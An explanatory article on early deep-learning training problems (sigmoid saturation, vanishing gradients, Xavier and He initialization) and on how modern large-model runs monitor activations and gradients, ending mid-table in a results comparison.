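# Inspecting Network Activations to Fix Training in Early Deep Learning

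## How deep networks were trained around 2010 and what can be measured inside them

Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, was difficult around 2010. Over the next five years, several researchers measured the signals inside these networks, identified a fault, and changed the network or its starting weights to fix it. In *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, Glorot and Bengio (2010) found units stuck at the end of their range, where they block learning, and proposed a rule for drawing the starting weights, now called Xavier initialization. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus later made pictures of what the units in a leading image classifier responded to, and altered its early layers because of what they saw. In 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues adapted Glorot and Bengio's rule to a newer kind of unit.

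These cases come up when people argue over whether understanding a network's internals helps anyone build a better one. When a model improved after someone inspected it, it is hard to tell how much the inspection contributed, because computers, datasets and network designs were all changing in the same years.

### A signal through two layers

Each unit in a layered network multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed curve called the activation function. The result is the unit's activation. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers.

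A small example network has two inputs, two hidden units and one output unit. Each unit applies the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−x), to the weighted sum of its inputs, and all biases are zero. The inputs are 1 and 2. The first hidden unit has weights 0.5 and −0.25, so its sum is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and its activation is 0.5. The second has weights 1 and 2, so its sum is 5 and its activation is 0.993. The output unit has weights 1 and −1, so its sum is 0.5 − 0.993 = −0.493 and its activation is 0.379, which can be read as the network's probability that a picture shows a cat.

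Suppose it does show a cat. The loss measures how wrong the output is. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the right answer, here −ln 0.379 = 0.97. The gradient for a weight is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss: θ ← θ − εg, where θ is the weights, g the gradient and ε the learning rate. Glorot and Bengio averaged g over ten images per step and chose ε based on the error after five million steps.

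Back-propagation computes all these gradients in one backward pass. At the output, the derivative of the loss with respect to the unit's sum is 0.379 − 1 = −0.621. The pass multiplies this by the output weights, 1 and −1, which gives −0.621 for the first hidden unit and 0.621 for the second. It then multiplies each value by the slope of the activation function at that unit's sum. The sigmoid's slope is 0.25 at the first unit's sum of 0 and 0.0066 at the second unit's sum of 5. The first unit's gradient is therefore −0.155 and the second's is 0.004, almost 38 times smaller. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first unit's weight on the first input moves from 0.5 to 0.516, and the second unit's moves from 1 to 0.9996.

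### Saturation and the vanishing gradient

The second hidden unit is saturated, meaning its sum is so far from zero that the curve is nearly flat there. The sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, with a maximum slope of only 0.25 at its midpoint. The hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, is also S-shaped, but it runs from −1 to 1 and passes through zero with a slope of 1. It flattens sooner than the sigmoid, and its slope is down to about 0.0002 when the sum is 5. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), which came into common use shortly after 2010, is zero for negative sums and rises with slope 1 for positive ones. It cannot saturate for positive sums, but a unit with a negative sum passes back no gradient.

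A saturated unit still produces a valid output in the forward pass, but the weights feeding it barely change, even if they are badly wrong. Weights in lower layers that depend on this unit for their gradient barely change either.

Depth makes this worse because the backward pass multiplies the gradient at every layer by one factor for the weights and one for the slopes. In a chain of single sigmoid units with weights of 1 between them, five layers shrink the gradient to 0.25⁵, just under a thousandth of its original size, even with every unit at its steepest point. Large weights counteract this shrinkage. For layers of many units, it is easier to track the variance, which measures how widely a set of numbers spreads around its mean. As long as the units stay on the straight middle part of their curve, each layer multiplies the variance of the signal by the product of the number of inputs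 to a unit, the variance of the weights, and the square of the slope. The same rule applies to the gradient's variance on the way back, with the number of outputs in place of the number of inputs.

Fleuret's lecture slides, *Parameter initialization*, show how the variance of a signal can grow from layer to layer. He sent 1,000 random vectors of five numbers each through four layers with no activation function and weights of variance 1. The variance of the signal was about 5 after the first layer, 268 after the second, 22,856 after the third and 588,038 after the fourth.

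Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, proved an early version of the shrinking-gradient case for recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step and feed their own last state back in. They wanted a network to hold one bit of information for a long time while ignoring noise. Ignoring noise means that small differences in the state shrink from one step to the next. A gradient measures how much a small difference at the start matters at the end, so it shrinks too, exponentially in the number of steps. If a network stores the bit reliably, gradient descent can therefore hardly learn what to store. In their smallest test, a single tanh unit feeding back into itself had to keep the sign of a signal from the first few steps, and training became extremely difficult once the sequence was long. They noted that a recurrent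 network, unrolled in time, is a very deep layered network with the same weights in every layer, so ordinary deep networks might have related trouble.

### Pre-training, and the puzzle it left

*A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* (Hinton, Osindero and Teh, 2006) presented the first widely used way around the difficulty, which was to train one layer at a time. The first layer learns to model the images without labels. The experimenter then freezes it, runs every image through it, and uses its activations as the data for the second layer, repeating the process for each layer above. A final stage adjusts all the layers together. On MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, the network got 1.25% of the test digits wrong, against 1.5% for the best back-propagation networks not tailored to the task.

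In *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks*, Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues soon used the same recipe to set the starting weights of ordinary classifiers. Pre-training cut the MNIST test error of a network with three hidden layers from 2.4% to 1.2%. Without pre-training, the deep network did worse than a network with a single hidden layer, which had an error of 1.9%. This is odd, because extra layers should at worst be useless, and the two deep networks differ only in their starting weights before the same gradient descent on the same labelled images.

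The deep network without pre-training fit its training images almost perfectly, with an error of 0.004%. The researchers suspected that its top layers were doing this alone, while the lower layers had learned almost nothing. To test this, they reduced the top hidden layer to 20 units. Training error rose to 0.59% without pre-training but stayed at zero with unsupervised pre-training. They concluded that pre-training mostly helps optimization, by giving the lower layers a useful starting point.

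In *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2010) came to a different view, although Yoshua Bengio was an author of both papers. They trained each kind of network from up to 400 random starts. With pre-training, test error on MNIST fell steadily from one hidden layer to four. Without it, error rose after two layers and varied far more from one start to the next, and at five layers they could not train the network at all. They argued that pre-training confines the weights to a region whose solutions carry over better to new images, rather than simply putting the weights in a suitable range. So at the start of 2010, researchers knew that pre-training worked but did not agree on why.

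Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, used neither. They ran plain back-propagation from random weights on a graphics card, which made it 40 times faster, and distorted the training digits anew in every pass, so hardly any image appeared twice. After 114.5 hours, a network with five hidden layers and 12 million weights reached 0.35% error on MNIST. The previous record, 0.39%, was set by a pre-trained convolutional network. The 1.2% above is not directly comparable because it came from training without distorted images. They knew about vanishing gradients, which they traced to Sepp Hochreiter's 1991 work, and asked whether deep networks might just need more training time. They concluded that progress in hardware may matter more than progress in algorithms.

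This is a serious objection to crediting insight for the progress, but the choice of starting weights complicates it. Cireşan and colleagues drew their starting weights from between −0.05 and 0.05 and gave no reason for the choice. The usual rule, which Erhan and colleagues followed, was ±1/√n for a unit with n inputs, or ±0.032 for a thousand inputs. By the variance rule, the wider range, together with the slightly steepened tanh that Cireşan and colleagues used, multiplies the signal's variance by about 1.09 at each layer of 1,000 units. The usual range with an ordinary tanh multiplies it by one third. One of Cireşan's networks, with nine hidden layers of 1,000 units, reached 0.44% error, and a lucky choice of starting weights may have contributed to that result along with the graphics card.

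### Convolution and ImageNet

Convolutional networks were one family of deep networks that had been trainable with back-propagation for years. They reuse the same few weights all over an image, so they have fewer weights to learn. A convolutional layer has small grids of weights called filters, each perhaps 3 by 3 pixels. A filter slides over the image, and at each position the layer multiplies the nine weights by the nine pixels underneath, adds up the products and applies the activation function. Each filter produces a grid of activations called a feature map. The stride is the number of pixels the filter moves at each step. On a 7-by-7-pixel image, a 3-by-3 filter produces a 5-by-5 map at stride 1 and a 3-by-3 map at stride 2, so a larger stride reduces computation but loses detail. Pooling shrinks a map further, for instance by keeping only the largest activation in each 2-by-2 block.

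Error rates on MNIST were below half a percent, which left little room to distinguish between good methods. The yearly ImageNet competition, which began in 2010, was a harder test. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe it from the organisers' perspective in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. Entrants sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, including 120 dog breeds. From 2012 to 2014, they had 1,281,167 labelled images for training, and the organisers scored their entries on another 100,000 images whose labels they withheld.

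Labelling every object in every photograph would have cost too much, so each photograph has only one label. But a photograph labelled "strawberry" may also show an apple, and an algorithm cannot determine which of the two the label names. The organisers therefore let each entry give five categories per image and counted a mistake only when the correct label was not among them. The top-5 error is the share of test images with such a mistake. Picking five categories at random would give a top-5 error of 99.5%. The organisers also tried counting only the first answer, and a measure that gives a smaller penalty for confusing two kinds of dog than for confusing a dog with a container ship. All three measures ranked the entries in the same order, and from 2012 the organisers used only the top-5 error.

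Systems built on hand-designed image features won the ImageNet competition in 2010 and 2011, and the convolutional network now called AlexNet won in 2012. For the next few years, researchers usually tracked the best results in image recognition by their ImageNet error.

### Three ways of looking inside

The computer calculates every activation and gradient in the course of training a network. Anyone running the training can print these values out, but there are far too many to read.

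One way to handle the activations is to reduce them to summary statistics. Glorot and Bengio ran the same 300 test images through a network at intervals during training and recorded the mean and spread of the activations in each layer. Such statistics take little compute to collect, and they show whether a layer has saturated or gradients shrink as they pass back through the network. They don't show what any unit has learned to detect, and researchers still have to guess why a layer saturated.

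Pictures of what a unit responds to are better for finding out what it detects. A first-layer unit's weights can be displayed directly as an image. For higher layers, Erhan and colleagues adjusted an input pattern step by step to maximize one unit's activation. In a pre-trained digit network, the results looked like pen strokes in the first layer, pieces of digits in the second and whole digits in the third. Without pre-training, the patterns for the second and third layers were much harder to interpret. Erhan and colleagues warned that one picture per unit does not show all the inputs that excite it. Someone also has to judge whether a picture looks wrong, and two people may disagree.

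The remaining way is to set a unit's activation to zero, or replace it with the value it had for another image, and check whether the output changes. If it does, the unit contributed to that output, which neither an average nor a picture can establish. But this is evidence about only one finished network. To learn whether a different design or different starting weights would give a better network, an experimenter has to make that one change and train again from the beginning, with the same data and the same amount of computing. Even if the new network is clearly better, the diagnosis that led to the change may still be wrong, since new starting weights can help for a reason other than the one their inventors had in mind.

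## Watching activations and gradients during training: the 2010 saturation study

Glorot and Bengio asked what goes wrong in a deep network that starts from random weights, rather than why pre-training helps. They trained such networks and recorded the activations and gradients in every layer throughout training. They were looking for saturated units, and also for units that never leave the linear middle part of their activation function. A stack of layers made only of these linear units can compute no more than a single linear layer could.

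### The networks and the measurements

The networks had one to five hidden layers of 1,000 units each. Glorot and Bengio compared the sigmoid, tanh and the newer softsign activation function, x/(1 + |x|). The softsign ranges from −1 to 1 like tanh but flattens far more slowly. At an input of 5, its slope is still 0.028, about 150 times that of tanh. The biases started at zero and the weights in the usual range of ±1/√n. For the comparison, they searched for the best learning rate and depth separately for each function, so that shared settings would not favor one over another.

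The study used four sets of images. Besides MNIST, it used CIFAR-10, which has small colour photographs of things such as frogs and trucks, and Small-ImageNet, which has grey 37-by-37-pixel pictures in ten broad groups such as reptiles and furniture. The researchers made the fourth set, Shapeset-3×2, themselves. Each of its images shows one or two shapes, chosen from triangles, parallelograms and ellipses, with random size, rotation, position and shade. The network has to name the shapes present, which gives nine possible answers, three for a single shape and six for a pair. A first version with only one shape per image was too easy.

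A program can generate unlimited Shapeset images, so a network cannot do well by memorizing its training set. If the network does badly, gradient descent has failed to find good weights. The curves below come from Shapeset, and Glorot and Bengio report similar behaviour on the other sets.

The activation statistics always came from the same 300 test images, so any change in them was due to changes in the weights. Activations are enough to detect saturation because each activation function's slope can be calculated from its output h: h(1 − h) for the sigmoid, 1 − h² for tanh and (1 − |h|)² for the softsign.

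For the sigmoid networks, Glorot and Bengio plotted the mean and standard deviation of each layer's activations. The mean can miss saturation in a tanh layer, since it is zero when half the units are stuck at −1 and half at 1. For the tanh networks, they therefore plotted the standard deviation and the 98th percentile, the value that only 2% of the activations exceed. When this percentile is close to 1, the layer has begun to saturate.

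### What happened in each kind of network

In a sigmoid network with four hidden layers, the top hidden layer's activations fell to 0 very early in training, while the lower three layers kept mean activations above 0.5. Around epoch 100, the top layer slowly began to recover. (An epoch is usually one pass through the training data, but Shapeset supplies unlimited data, so here it is just a unit of training time.) As the top layer recovered, the first hidden layer began to saturate and its activations settled. In a network with five hidden layers, the top layer never recovered during training.

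The sigmoid network's recovery from saturation surprised Glorot and Bengio more than its collapse did. The gradient through a saturated unit is not quite zero, so over many steps the network can slowly leave saturation. They think this explains the plateaus sometimes seen in training, when the loss stays flat for a long time and then drops. Someone watching only the loss could not tell a stuck network from one that had nothing left to learn. Even after it recovered, the sigmoid network settled on a worse solution than the tanh and softsign networks.

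With tanh, saturation began in the first hidden layer and moved up through the network one layer at a time, and the top layer did not collapse. By the end of training, the activations had clustered at −1, at 1 and around 0, with the lower layers heavily saturated. None of these values is very useful, because a unit at −1 or 1 blocks the gradient and a unit near 0 is almost linear. Glorot and Bengio wrote that the reason for this sequence "remains to be understood". The order is surprising if one expects the lowest layers to receive the weakest gradients and therefore change least.

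The softsign layers moved together, quickly at first and then slowly, and saturated less. At the end of training, many activations had magnitudes between 0.6 and 0.8, where the softsign curve bends. Units in this range are clearly nonlinear but still have slopes between 0.16 and 0.04. A tanh unit has a slope of 0.02 at an activation of 0.99 and 0.002 at 0.999.

### Why the top sigmoid layer might fall to zero

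Glorot and Bengio proposed a hypothesis to explain the sigmoid collapse. The network computes its answer as softmax(b + Wh), where h is the list of activations in the top hidden layer, W the output weights and b the output biases. The sum b + Wh gives each class a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

At the start, the lower layers have random weights, so h varies from image to image in ways that have little to do with the right answer. The biases are the same for every image, and training adjusts them quickly. Soon the network predicts each class about as often as it occurs, and Wh only adds noise to that guess. If the nine Shapeset answers are equally common, the biases alone give each a probability of 1/9 and a loss of ln 9 = 2.20. If Wh then raises the score of one answer by 1 on every image, regardless of which answer is right, the average loss rises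 to 2.26.

Gradient descent therefore pushes Wh towards zero, which it can do by pushing h towards zero. This does no harm with tanh or softsign units, which are steepest at 0, so the lower layers still receive gradients and can learn something useful. A sigmoid unit only outputs 0 at the flat end of its curve, so pushing h towards zero cuts off most of the gradient that the lower layers need. The pressure on h continues as long as the lower layers produce nothing useful, but they still improve slowly. Once h carries information about the class, the top layer's activations rise again.

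This explanation is plausible, and it fits two other observations. The top layer does not collapse in a tanh network, or in a pre-trained sigmoid network, whose lower layers already compute something useful when supervised training begins. But Glorot and Bengio measured h falling to 0, not the size of Wh relative to b, which is what the hypothesis is about. They also did not train a network without output biases to see if the collapse went away.

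The comparison with tanh also can't isolate the effect of the sigmoid's mean, because the two functions differ in two ways. The sigmoid is not centred on zero, and its steepest slope is only a quarter as large. Subtracting 0.5 from the sigmoid would centre it without changing its slope, so testing that function would have separated the two effects, but Glorot and Bengio didn't test it. In their abstract, they nevertheless present it as a finding that the sigmoid is unsuitable "because of its mean value", which is a stronger claim than they make in the body of the paper.

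### Gradients that shrink without saturation

Gradients can also shrink in a network where no unit is saturated. Glorot and Bengio credit this observation to David Bradley's doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *Learning In Modular Systems* (Bradley, 2010). They date the thesis to 2009, but the university dates it to May 2010. Bradley was working on robots that drive off-road, whose software is a chain of modules, such as one that classifies the terrain and one that plans a path. Gradient descent had worked for chains of two or three modules but rarely for longer ones, except in convolutional networks.

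Bradley studied networks with linear activations at every layer. Just after random initialization, the variance of the back-propagated gradient decreased layer by layer from the output to the input. Linear units cannot saturate, so the initial weights must have caused this. Bradley favoured a remedy close to pre-training, in which the modules first learn from the data and gradient descent then adjusts them together, whereas Glorot and Bengio changed the range of the random initial weights.

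In their tanh networks, Glorot and Bengio saw the same shrinking back-propagated gradients just after the usual random initialization. To their surprise, the gradients of the weights were about equally large in every layer. This happens because a weight's gradient is the product of the activation that enters through the weight and the back-propagated gradient of the unit it feeds. With the usual starting weights, the variance of the activations falls to about a third at each layer on the way up, and the variance of the back-propagated gradients does the same on the way down. Over four layers, a variance falls to 1/81 and the typical size to 1/9. The first layer therefore multiplies full-size inputs by gradients at a ninth of their size, while the fifth multiplies inputs at a ninth of their size by full-size gradients, so the products are equal.

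I think this is the paper's most useful warning for anyone monitoring a network, because the obvious interpretation of the back-propagated gradients is wrong.

Someone who logged only those would conclude that the lower layers were learning more slowly than the upper ones, even though their weights received equally large gradients at the start of training.

Early in training, the initial trend in the back-propagated gradients reversed, so they no longer shrank towards the input. The weight gradients began to differ between layers and became larger in the lower ones. This may be related to tanh saturation starting in the lowest layers, although Glorot and Bengio do not make the connection. They could not calculate these changes because the variance rule assumes that the weights are independent of the activations, which is no longer true once training begins.

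Glorot and Bengio also measured how much each layer, on average, stretches or shrinks a small change in its input. The factor was about 0.5 with the usual starting weights and about 0.8 with their proposed rule for setting them. Under the new rule, gradients did not shrink as they passed back through the layers at the start of training, and the weight gradients stayed similar across layers during training.

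Measurements like these can show where and when training fails, for example in the top hidden layer during the first epochs, but they don't determine which remedy to use. The sigmoid curves are consistent with replacing the activation function (as was later done with the ReLU), changing the starting weights or pre-training. In their conclusions, Glorot and Bengio called monitoring "a powerful investigative tool" and said that many of their observations remained unexplained.

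### Monitoring in large training runs

Developers of large language models now routinely monitor their training runs. In the Stanford lecture *What's Going On Inside My Model?*, Katanforoosh lists the gradient norm among the signals that laboratories watch to catch instabilities early. The gradient norm is the overall size of the gradient across all the weights, so it summarizes the whole network's gradient in one number per step.

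The gradient norm may not give much warning of a sudden jump in the loss. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open language models, the largest with 375 billion parameters (weights and biases). The loss sometimes jumped while the largest model trained, and 40 times the run had to restart from a saved copy older than the latest one. The developers checked whether the gradient norm had risen before the jumps. In the last ten steps before a jump, a rise of one standard deviation in the norm's logarithm nearly doubled the odds of a jump. Between 11 and 100 steps ahead, the norm carried no measurable information about whether a jump was coming. The developers do not count the late rise as a warning, since it may be part of the jump itself.

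Small networks may be easier to predict. *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation* (2026) reports that simple rules applied to the recent loss predicted nearly every jump in held-out runs of small models learning a form of arithmetic.

Measurements of particular parts of a network have led to more specific changes. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes one involving attention, the mechanism by which a language model combines information from different words. In each attention head, the model computes a query vector and a key vector for every word or piece of a word. It multiplies a query by a key to get a score called the attention logit. A softmax then turns the logits into weights that determine how much information the head takes from each word. With only two words, each weight is the sigmoid of the difference between their logits, so an attention head can saturate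 much as a sigmoid unit does.

The Kimi Team, at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, trained a test model with 53 billion parameters and found that its largest attention logit quickly passed 1,000. In their experience, logits that large usually lead to jumps in the loss and occasionally to a run that never recovers. The problem was more common with Muon than with AdamW, the standard update rule, but the team wanted to use Muon because models trained with it learn more from the same amount of text. One existing remedy caps the logits, but the products of queries and keys can still grow before the cap is applied. Another rescales the queries and keys, but it did not suit the compressed form of attention in their model.

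Their own fix, QK-Clip, checks the largest logit S in each head after every training step. If S is above a threshold of 100, it shrinks the weights that produce that head's queries and keys enough to bring the logit back to 100. In an ordinary attention head, it multiplies the query weights and the key weights by √(100/S) each. If the largest logit is 400, both sets of weights are halved, which cuts the logit to a quarter, or 100. The forward pass already computes the logits, so the measurement adds little work. The team clips each head separately because only a few heads have logits that grow too large.

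They then trained Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) without any jumps in the loss. In the first 70,000 steps, 12.7% of the heads triggered the clip at least once. After that, every head stayed below the threshold, so the clip had no effect.

This is decent evidence that QK-Clip controls the logits, but weaker evidence that the full model needed it, because the Kimi Team did not report a full-size run without the clip. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models, one with a stricter threshold of 30 and one with no clip, and the loss curves were nearly the same. That shows the clip does little harm at that size. Their explanation of why Muon makes logits grow is a hypothesis, like the 2010 explanation of the sigmoid. Muon changes the weights about equally in many directions at once, which may make an update more likely to reinforce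 a direction in which the weights are already large. Growth in the query weights and growth in the key weights then multiply in the logits.

Later work suggests that the logits are only part of the problem. *Musec* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports that small language models trained with Muon and QK-Clip still oscillated at a high learning rate. At the highest rate it tested, two of the three model sizes failed to train.

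A large logit is also not always a fault. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a largest logit of about 4,800 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a finished and widely used model. Between 26 and 28 of its heads were above Kimi's threshold of 100. During further training, the maximum stayed within 1% of its original value, so QK-Clip had nothing to fix. Similarly, *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found that the size of the extreme activations in language models is largely independent of how well the models predict text. Growth during training is probably a better warning sign than any fixed level.

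The loss can also look healthy when something inside the network does not. In *Step 3.5 Flash*, the StepFun Team (2026) trained a model of 196 billion parameters in which most layers contain 288 small sub-networks, called experts. A router picks eight of them for each token. Monitoring so many parts was difficult because the 4,096 processors produced nearly six million measurements per training step, and collecting them in the ordinary way would have roughly doubled the time per step. The team built a separate server to receive the measurements in the background, which reduced the added time to about a tenth of a second.

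They logged the size of each expert's output. In the deepest layers, the output of one or two experts grew explosively while the median expert's output stayed the same, and the training loss showed almost no sign of it. An average over the layer could have hidden much of this, so they tracked the ratio of the largest output to the median. Shrinking the weights of the experts with exploding outputs, much as QK-Clip does for attention, only delayed the explosion, but capping the activations inside the experts stopped it.

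The StepFun Team then looked up which tokens triggered the largest activations. Many were the first token of a very common pair. An expert had specialized in such a pair, and the best output for it was a near-certain prediction of the second token. The model adds up the outputs of all its layers and rescales the sum to a fixed size before making its prediction, so an enormous output from one expert can dominate the result. If that output is a hundred times as long as everything else combined, the rest can change the sum's direction by no more than about 0.6 degrees.

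This also suggests why shrinking the weights failed. Each expert multiplies two lists of numbers element by element. In the runaway experts, both lists were of ordinary size, but their large entries fell in the same few places, so the products were huge. As a check, the team fed a runaway expert the input pattern that its router selects, and the expert's output alone predicted the second token about as the real text would. The loss curves with and without the cap were indistinguishable, so the cap was shown to lower the risk of numerical overflow but not to improve text prediction.

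## Deriving the starting weights: from Xavier to He initialization

To keep gradients from shrinking, Glorot and Bengio derived a formula for the range of the starting weights. They used the variance rule to choose a range that keeps each layer's output signal about as large as its input. Five years later, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) repeated the calculation for ReLU networks in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* and found that the variance of the weights should be twice as large.

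### The Xavier rule

The calculation applies to a network before its first training step. It assumes the weights average zero and are independent of one another and of the signals, and that the biases are zero. It also assumes every unit is in its linear regime, where its weighted input sum is close enough to zero for the activation function to be a straight line of slope 1. The linear assumption suits tanh and softsign but not the sigmoid, whose slope at zero is less than 1.

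A unit with n_in inputs computes a sum s of n_in products, each a weight times an activation z from the layer below. When two independent quantities both average zero, the variance of their product is the product of their variances. The variances of independent terms also add up, so

Var(s) = n_in · Var(W) · Var(z).

With a slope of 1, the unit's activation has the same variance as its sum. The signal therefore keeps its size from layer to layer if n_in · Var(W) = 1, which is the forward condition.

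In the backward pass, each unit sums the gradients from the n_out units it feeds, each multiplied by a weight. The same argument gives the backward condition, n_out · Var(W) = 1.

Both conditions can hold only when neighbouring layers have the same width. For other cases, Glorot and Bengio proposed a compromise:

Var(W) = 2 / (n_in + n_out).

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 250 outputs, this gives a weight variance of 0.0016. The layer then multiplies the variance of the forward signal by 1.6 and that of the gradient by 0.4.

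They drew the weights uniformly between −a and a. Such a distribution has variance a²/3, so a variance of 2/(n_in + n_out) requires a = √6/√(n_in + n_out), or about 0.055 between two layers of 1,000 units. The older rule set a to 1/√n, or 0.032 for the same layers, which gives a variance of 1/(3n) and so n · Var(W) = 1/3. Over five layers, the variance of the signal falls to (1/3)⁵ = 1/243 of its original value, and its typical size to about 1/16. The new rule widens the range by a factor of only √3 when layers are equally wide, but the effect compounds from layer to layer.

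In Fleuret's four linear layers, the variance of a signal had reached 588,038. When he divided the weights by the square root of the number of inputs, the variance after the fourth layer was only 1.24.

The average stretch factors that Glorot and Bengio measured, 0.8 under the new rule and 0.5 under the old one, also fit the algebra. The new rule sets the average squared stretch to 1, so the plain average is below 1. For a large random square matrix with n · Var(W) = 1, the plain average is 8/(3π), or about 0.85. Under the old rule, it is about 0.49.

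The derivation gives less reason to blame Xavier initialization than one might expect, because the weight gradients start out about equal in every layer. They are all too small by about the same factor, so a higher learning rate can compensate. Only the bias gradients, which equal the back-propagated gradients, differ between layers.

### What the rule changed in 2010

Glorot and Bengio report these final test errors for networks with five hidden layers:

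| Activation function and starting weights | Shapeset | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Small-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh, older rule | 27.15% | 1.76% | 55.9% | 70.58% |
| Tanh, new rule | 15.60% | 1.64% | 52.92% | 68.57% |
| Softsign, older rule | 16.27% | 1.64% | 55.78% | 69.14% |
| Softsign, new rule | 16.06% | 1.72% | 53.8% | 68.13% |
| Sigmoid, older rule | 82.61% | 2.21% | 57.28% | 70.66% |

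The rule cut the tanh network's error on Shapeset by more than 11 percentage points, but by only 0.12 points on MNIST and two or three points on the other two sets. With softsign, the error barely changed on Shapeset and rose slightly on MNIST. The sigmoid network did only slightly better than guessing among nine answers on Shapeset.

The explanation behind the rule doesn't fully account for the softsign results. Softsign has the same slope at zero as tanh, so according to the algebra, the older rule shrinks signals and gradients just as much in a softsign network, yet that network still reached 16.27%. Shrinkage at the start therefore can't be the whole reason the tanh network got stuck at 27.15%. The layer-by-layer saturation that follows in tanh networks, which the algebra does not describe, probably matters too. Glorot and Bengio thought that softsign's gentler curve makes it more robust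 to the choice of starting weights.

They also tried to fix the tanh network without changing its starting weights, by estimating a separate learning rate for every weight. This reduced the error, but less than the new rule did, and using both reduced it the most.

The best MNIST error in the table, 1.64%, is well above the 1.2% of the earlier pre-trained network and the 0.35% that Cireşan and colleagues reached. But the new rule closed much of the gap between networks with and without pre-training, which made pre-training easier to drop.

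### ReLU and the factor of two

Glorot and Bengio's calculation does not apply to ReLUs, which output zero for half of their possible sums and so are not linear around zero. Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft Research repeated the calculation but accounted for the ReLU's effect on the signal.

If the weights are symmetric around zero and the biases are zero, the sums y in a layer are symmetric around zero too. The ReLU sets the negative half to zero and leaves the positive half alone, so it halves the average of the squares. Take the four sums −2, −1, 1 and 2. Their average square is 2.5. After the ReLU they are 0, 0, 1 and 2, with an average square of 1.25. The quantity that matters for the next layer is this average square and not the variance, because ReLU outputs no longer average zero. For layer l the calculation gives

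Var(y_l) = ½ · n · Var(W) · Var(y_(l−1)).

To keep the variance constant, Var(W) must be 2/n, which gives a standard deviation of √(2/n). In a convolutional layer, n is the number of pixels in the filter times the number of incoming feature maps.

The backward calculation also has a factor of ½, but here it comes from the ReLU's slope. The slope is 1 for half of the sums and 0 for the other half, so on average the ReLU halves the gradient's variance. The backward condition has the same formula as the forward one, but uses the number of outgoing feature maps instead of incoming ones.

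He and colleagues dropped the compromise between the two conditions because satisfying either one is enough. If the weights satisfy the backward condition, each layer multiplies the forward variance by the ratio of its incoming to its outgoing maps. Multiplied across the network, these ratios reduce to the first layer's incoming maps divided by the last layer's outgoing maps. In a network that widens from 64 maps to 512, the forward variance therefore falls to 1/8 of its initial value, however many layers there are.

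Most builders of convolutional networks at the time followed AlexNet and drew all weights with a standard deviation of 0.01. A team at Oxford, whose networks are known as VGG, had found that their deeper networks would not train this way, and started them from a shallower trained network. He and colleagues used one of the VGG designs, with ten convolutional layers of 3-by-3 filters, to work out how much a gradient shrinks between the tenth layer and the second:

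| Filters in the layer | Number of layers | Derived standard deviation | Shrinkage per layer at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 0.059 | 5.9 |
| 128 | 2 | 0.042 | 4.2 |
| 256 | 2 | 0.029 | 2.9 |
| 512 | 4 | 0.021 | 2.1 |

The total is 5.9 × 4.2² × 2.9² × 2.1⁴, or about 17,000, although no single layer is off by more than a factor of six.

### Tests with 14, 22 and 30 layers

For ReLU networks, the Xavier rule makes the standard deviation of the starting weights too small by a factor of √2 in each layer. This error compounds to a factor of about 2,000 over 22 layers and about 33,000 over 30 layers.

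He and colleagues used both rules to train 22-layer and 30-layer networks on ImageNet. At 22 layers, both rules worked, though error began to fall earlier with He initialization. At 30 layers, the network with He initialization learned, but the Xavier network stalled completely. To confirm that the Xavier network's gradients were vanishing, they checked whether weight decay was the only thing still contributing to them. Weight decay is a small, constant pull of every weight towards zero, so the total gradient is never quite zero, even when the network has stopped learning.

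Where both rules worked, they led to nearly the same accuracy. On a 14-layer network, the top-1 error (the share of images for which the model's best guess is wrong) was 33.82% with the new rule and 33.90% with Xavier. The difference is 40 of the 50,000 validation images, and He and colleagues did not count it as an advantage.

They built the 30-layer network, which only their rule could train, by adding 16 convolutional layers to the 14-layer one. It was less accurate than the smaller network, with a top-1 error of 38.56%. When they added three to nine layers to their 22-layer network, both training and test error were worse over the first 20 epochs. So in early 2015 the new rule had removed an obstacle to depth, but more depth did not yet help. Making very deep networks more accurate required a change of architecture, the residual connections of ResNet.

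The exact factor also seems to matter less in shallow networks. *Weight Initialization and Variance Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports a sweep over 25 values for the standard deviation of the initial weights in plain ReLU networks, which trained well anywhere between 0.01 and 0.1.

### What produced the 4.94%

The 2015 paper became famous for its top-5 error of 4.94% on ImageNet, below the 5.1% estimated for a trained human annotator. The new starting weights were one of several changes that led to this result.

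An ordinary ReLU is flat for negative sums. The parametric ReLU, or PReLU, has a slope a there, which the network learns along with its weights, starting from 0.25. The condition on the starting weights becomes ½(1 + a²) · n · Var(W) = 1. With a = 0 this is the He rule, and with a = 1 the unit is linear and the condition reduces to the forward half of the Xavier rule. On the 14-layer network, PReLU lowered the top-1 error from 33.82% to 32.64%. A version with one shared slope per layer, which adds just 13 parameters to the network, reached 32.71%.

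After training, He and colleagues found that the slopes averaged about 0.6 in the first layer and were below 0.3 in most of the deeper layers. They suggested that the first layer, which has few filters and mostly detects edges, gets more out of each filter by also passing on its negative responses. This was an interpretation of a finished network, and they did not change the design because of it.

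The published results allow a rough division of the improvement over the best earlier single network, a 19-layer VGG:

| Network | Top-5 error | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| VGG, 19 layers | 7.1% | |
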